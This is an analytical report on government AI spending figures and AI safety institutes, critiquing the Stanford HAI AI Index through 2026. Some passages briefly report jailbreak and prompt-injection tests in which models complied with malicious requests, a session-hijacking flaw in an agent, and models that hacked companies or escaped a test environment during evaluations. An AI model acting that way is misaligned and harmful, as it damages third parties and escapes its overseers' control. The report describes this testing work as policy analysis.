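Stanford HAI found 2,678 US contracts worth $5.2 billion and 18,399 US grants worth $19.7 billion. Britain spent the most on contracts in Europe, with $568 million, followed by Germany with $278 million and France with $190 million. These three made up 56% of European contract spending, which implies a total of about $1.9 billion.

In 2023, US contracts came to $831 million and European ones to $581 million. The difference grew until 2020 and then shrank for three years, so Stanford HAI concluded that Europe was closing the gap. But the same section rightly calls comparisons between countries "premature". Europe's grants are unknown, and the US government gave out $4.5 billion in AI grants in 2023, more than five times its spending on contracts. The *Policy Highlights* cite the $831 million to name the United States the world leader in public AI investment, although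 the data cover only the United States and Europe.

The United States and Europe bought AI for different purposes. The Department of Defense accounted for 75% of US AI contract spending in 2023, while defence bodies accounted for 0.84% in Europe. General public services made up 64% of the European total and education 12%. European governments can keep some sensitive defence contracts out of the public database, so Europe's actual defence share may be higher.

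The American share is also easy to misread because it covers contracts but not grants. The health department and the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, give out most of the grants. If we use the 2026 edition's figures for 2024 and add grants to contracts and similar agreements, the Department of Defense's share falls from 74% to about 12%.

### The 2026 restatement

The 2026 edition reports lower US totals even though it adds a year of data. It lists $15.9 billion in grants and $3.9 billion in contracts for 2013 to 2024. It also adds $650 million in Other Transaction Agreements, flexible deals outside the normal procurement rules. Readers can use the charts to compare the two editions over the same years, 2013 to 2023.

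| Spending, 2013–23 | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| US grants | $19.7 billion | $10.8 billion |
| US contracts | $5.2 billion | $3.2 billion |
| British contracts | $0.57 billion | $1.14 billion |

The US totals fell because the researchers changed how they count awards that last several years. Under the old rule, if one payment in an award mentioned AI, they counted the whole award from its beginning. Suppose an agency gave a university $10 million for cancer research in 2016 and another $1 million in 2022 to add machine learning. Under the old rule, they would count $11 million, most of it in 2016, before the project had anything to do with AI. Under the new rule, they count only the money committed from the first mention of AI onward, in this case the $1 million in 2022.

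Stanford HAI explains that agencies had increasingly been adding AI work to existing awards, which inflated the figures for earlier years. The correction reduced recorded US grants by more than half for the years before 2023, but by only about a tenth for 2023, to $4.0 billion.

The doubling of Britain's total is harder to explain, since the appendix describes nearly the same British sources as before. About $0.6 billion of the new total comes from 2021. A few large framework agreements could produce a jump like that. These agreements set terms and a maximum budget for future purchases, and European databases usually record the maximum, not what the buyer later spends. The US figures, by contrast, are obligations, sums the government has legally committed to pay.

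The difference between a contract's potential value and the money obligated can be huge. In a separate count, *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) looked at US contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 whose descriptions mention AI. The government had obligated $7.2 billion, but the contracts' potential value was $91.8 billion, almost 13 times as much. In their first batch of contracts, which ended in January 2022, the potential value was only 1.4 times the obligations. Because this ratio varies so much, no fixed ratio can convert European maximums into figures comparable with American obligations.

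Because of this difference, Stanford HAI now presents the two regions separately. The claim that Europe was closing the gap no longer has a basis, although the new figures would seem to support it even more strongly if the regions were comparable. Subtracting each year's running total from the next gives $0.64 billion in US contracts and $0.68 billion in European ones for 2023, and $0.69 billion and $1.25 billion for 2024. European governments may well be buying more AI, but they may also just be signing more framework agreements with high maximums. The old comparison probably had the same flaw, since most of its European data came from the same databases.

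Even the level of US spending is uncertain. Denford and his co-authors put it at $7.2 billion over two and a half years. That averages nearly $3 billion a year, about four times the Index's figure for contracts in 2024. Their period includes more recent contracts, and they searched contract descriptions for "artificial intelligence" or "AI" instead of following individual payments. It is unclear how much of the difference each factor explains.

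### Why pledges and contracts can't be compared

Of the five pledging countries, the Index has contract data only for France. The 2026 edition puts French AI contracts at $320 million for 2013 to 2024. The €109 billion pledge is more than 300 times as large, which might suggest that France spends very little compared with what it pledges.

The €109 billion pledge and the contract total barely overlap. If a company builds a data centre near Paris with its own money, no French public body signs a contract for it, so it doesn't appear in the procurement database. Companies could invest the full amount without changing the contract total. The pledge also covers future years, while the contract total covers awards already made.

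The contract total isn't a good measure of what the French state spends on AI either, because it leaves out grants and public investments in companies. In a committee of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, a questioner put public funding for AI since 2018 at €2.5 billion. That is several times the contract total, which covers a longer period, and it is a better measure of the state's own spending. Checking Macron's pledge would require a record of what companies have spent on French data centres, which procurement data doesn't include.

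## Government AI safety institutes

Canada's 2024 budget package included CA$50 million, about 2% of the total, for an AI safety institute. Stanford HAI made the spread of such institutes one of the chapter's headline findings. The chapter reports that the first two emerged in the United Kingdom and the United States in November 2023, and that governments pledged nine more at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Like the investment pledges, this finding rests on a timeline of news events selected by the Index's steering committee, not on a dataset, and the chapter gives no rule for what counts as an institute.

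### What counts as an institute

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models, researches their risks and shares its methods. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, examines the British, American and Japanese institutes. All three focus on safety evaluations, in which staff give a model tasks to find out what it can do and how it behaves. For example, they might check whether it can help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. The institutes also write voluntary guidelines for companies and work with other governments.

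None of the three has regulatory powers. They get access to unreleased models because the developers allow it, but they cannot require a company to hand over a model or stop its release if a test goes badly.

The British institute began in April 2023 as a government taskforce on advanced models. It became the AI Safety Institute that November, when Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. By October 2024 it had around £100 million and dozens of researchers, while its American counterpart had $10 million and about a dozen staff.

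The EU AI Office is the hardest body to classify. It has a safety unit, evaluates general-purpose models and represents the EU at meetings of the institutes, but it is also a regulator that enforces the AI Act and can penalise companies that break it. Araujo and colleagues keep it apart from the first three institutes but include it in a wider list of seven jurisdictions with similar bodies. That makes sense for a list of governments that test models, but a discussion of whether voluntary access works should contrast the AI Office with the institutes that rely on such access. Araujo and colleagues leave out the Chinese AI Safety Network, a group of research organisations, because the government seems to have little involvement in it.

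### The nine pledges at Seoul

Ten countries and the EU signed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). They "commend the collective work to create or expand" public institutions for AI safety and state a "shared ambition" to develop an international network. They also intend to share information about models and make their testing methods compatible, where appropriate. No signatory promises to found an institute, and the text has no deadlines or budgets.

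The summit's main declaration comes slightly closer. In the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the participants support "existing and ongoing efforts" to create or expand institutes, research programmes or other relevant institutions. A country could sign that without planning its own institute. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI* likewise describes the agreement as bringing together existing institutes.

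The chapter's nine names are the signatories of the Seoul Statement other than Britain and the United States. Stanford HAI probably mistook the list of signatories for a list of pledges. Its own timeline gives a more accurate account, in which countries had launched or announced institutes since the Bletchley summit and then signed a letter of intent in Seoul to form a network.

Several of the nine bodies also predate the summit. Japan founded its institute in February 2024, and the chapter itself dates Canada's announcement to April. Singapore gave the role to its Digital Trust Centre, which had existed since June 2022, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network*. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, counted Japan's and Singapore's institutes and the EU AI Office's safety unit among the steps signatories had taken since Bletchley.

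The table compares the nine with the seven jurisdictions that Araujo and colleagues listed in October 2024 and with the international network's first members in November 2024.

| Signatory | Body | On the October 2024 list | First network member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | institute, February 2024 | yes | yes |
| European Union | AI Office, early 2024 | yes | yes |
| Canada | announced April 2024 | yes | yes |
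| Singapore | existing centre, new role in May 2024 | yes | yes |
| France | evaluation centre, July 2024 | yes | yes |
| South Korea | institute, November 2024 | no | yes |
| Australia | announced November 2025 | no | yes |
| Germany | not listed | no | no |
| Italy | not listed | no | no |

South Korea fits the chapter's account best, because it hosted the summit and opened an institute six months later. Australia announced one a year and a half after the summit. Germany and Italy signed in Seoul but did not join the network.

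Kenya joined the network without having signed in Seoul. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* traces Kenya's membership to a September 2024 announcement by the US secretaries of commerce and state. Members don't need an institute in the strict sense, since the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) describes them in its mission statement as "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices". The network planned to work on research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. The United States was its first chair, and the network announced more than $11 million for research.

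Stanford HAI is right that the institutes spread and began to coordinate in 2024. But nine is the number of signatories to a statement, so it isn't a count of new institutes.

### New names in 2025

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also set up, with the Home Office (the interior ministry), a team on criminal misuse of AI.

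The United States went further in June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He described CAISI as industry's main point of contact in government for testing. He told it to evaluate American and foreign systems, and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. The institute, which Araujo and colleagues had defined by its focus on safety, thus gained a commercial purpose as well.

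The testing changed less than the names suggest. In 2024, Araujo and colleagues described evaluations of cyber, chemical and biological misuse as the core of the institutes' work, and both bodies kept those subjects. The British institute gave up work on bias, which had never been central. Araujo and colleagues cite critics who had complained that the institutes might neglect fairness and bias.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network also dropped "safety" from its name. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to the network's evolving priorities and the pace of AI development. The ten members were still the same in 2026. India, which announced its own institute in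 January 2025, is not among them.

### What the institutes produce

The British institute released Inspect, a software toolkit for testing models, in May 2024. An evaluator supplies a set of tasks, a procedure for putting them to the model and a method for scoring the answers. Inspect then runs the test and records the results. It can test a model's knowledge, reasoning and ability to act on its own. Because Inspect is open-source, companies and universities can run the same tests as the government. The institute said Inspect was the first testing platform of its kind from a government-backed body.

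Evaluations of particular models are the other main product. In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones, on 19 benchmarks. It tested security as well as ability. In one security test, CAISI gave the models overtly malicious requests together with a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. In another, CAISI planted malicious instructions in material that AI agents read while working for a user. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents built on the American models.

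These are large differences in weaknesses that matter to buyers. But the jailbreak result measures how easily safeguards fail, not how much harm the answers could do. A weak model that answers everything may be less dangerous than a strong one that refuses 92% of the time. CAISI also had an interest in the outcome, since its new purpose included promoting American AI, and Lutnick used the results to warn against relying on foreign models. DeepSeek publishes its models' trained parameters, so CAISI could run the tests without the company's cooperation. It could not do the same with unreleased versions of most leading American models.

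The network's members mainly produce advice on how to test. They met in Seoul in 2026, alongside a machine learning conference, and completed their first joint guidance for outside evaluators. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers how to define a test's purpose, choose benchmarks and make results comparable. It also covers capability elicitation, which means trying prompts, tools and settings until the model performs as well as it can. Institutes that elicit differently can get different scores from the same model, and the one with the lower score may miss a dangerous ability.

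Three members also published papers on open questions:

- Singapore's institute discussed how to test a whole AI system, including its tools and surroundings, instead of the model alone.
- Canada's argued for as much transparency as possible about methods, but for withholding details that could help someone misuse a model or contaminate later tests.
- France's, now called the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, advised evaluators with limited resources to begin with the decision that a test should inform, and to ask which results would change it.

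All of this is guidance for evaluators and does not require developers to submit models. The network plans to work next on testing agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

### Who tests models for the US government

In 2026 President Trump gave intelligence and security agencies the leading role in testing AI models. His Executive Order 14409 of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), required a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The Treasury, the NSA and the cyber defence agency CISA were to design the programme. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, had only a consulting role through its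 standards institute, and the order does not mention CAISI.

Under the programme, a developer can ask the government whether a model is covered, and can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. This access period may end well before a public launch. Participation is voluntary, and the order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance.

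The classified measurements cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not meet the order's definition of a covered model. CAISI's separate agreements with developers do include biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The firm also noted that assessments under the order may build on CAISI's existing evaluations.

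The administration finalised the tests by August 3. Days earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that some of its models hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests, and OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The White House did not immediately explain how it would measure the models or report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to all AI models but did not name the participating companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

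The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, had sued for documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government that month. The administration then declined to produce the key documents, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported.

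CAISI has become less visible and less independent. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) reported in June that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on leading models. By November CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the president's preferred term for AI. It had no permanent leader, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. Its budget was still $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's.

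Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that CAISSI still takes part in testing before release. The story, based on a report in The Information, also says that three senior CAISSI officials were to move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. The NSA decides which models the programme covers. Both it and CAISSI take part in testing, but nobody outside the government and the companies can say exactly how the two divide the work.

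The programme may also be less voluntary than the order provides. On December 6, VandeHei (2026) compared it to "a secret regulatory regime" in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* and reported that the NSA had privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models. VandeHei also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISSI of unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption, and that the administration had asked them to pause that work. It is unclear whether all of them did. If the account is right, the NSA has in practice some of the blocking power that the order disclaims. However, the account concerns private conversations, and the framework's secrecy makes it hard to check.

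### Whether voluntary testing makes AI safer

Critics object that the institutes depend on the companies they test. An institute that publishes harsh findings may lose access to the next model. Araujo and colleagues call the relationship with industry productively close, but report the concern that it might affect the institutes' impartiality. American critics now also worry that the White House could mute or alter findings to please the same companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people shouldn't have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith" instead of verifiable evidence.

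The Associated Press contrasts AI testing with car safety testing. The US road safety agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. An AI institute has the advantage that it may test a product before release, but it sets no binding standards and may publish nothing. Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) argues that frontier AI is exposing the limits of current testing systems, and even a regulator with the legal power to compel access would face the same limits.

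The institutes' best reply is that companies fix the flaws the institutes find. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had discovered two new security flaws in its ChatGPT agent. An attacker who combined them with a trick that misled the agent could take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. Companies have good reason to accept this help, because they can lose customers if their products are insecure. Voluntary access also lets a government build expertise before it has a law to enforce, and a company may show more to an adviser than to a body that can fine it.

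This reply works for flaws that are easy to fix. It is much weaker when a finding would delay or stop the release of a profitable model, because the company then has a reason to resist and the institute cannot force it to act. The French institute advises asking which results would change a decision, and that question is a fair test of the institutes themselves. The EU AI Office can impose sanctions after a bad result, while the British institute has to persuade the developer. In the United States, the NSA may be able to do more than persuade, but the framework and the results are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether its tests have made any model safer.
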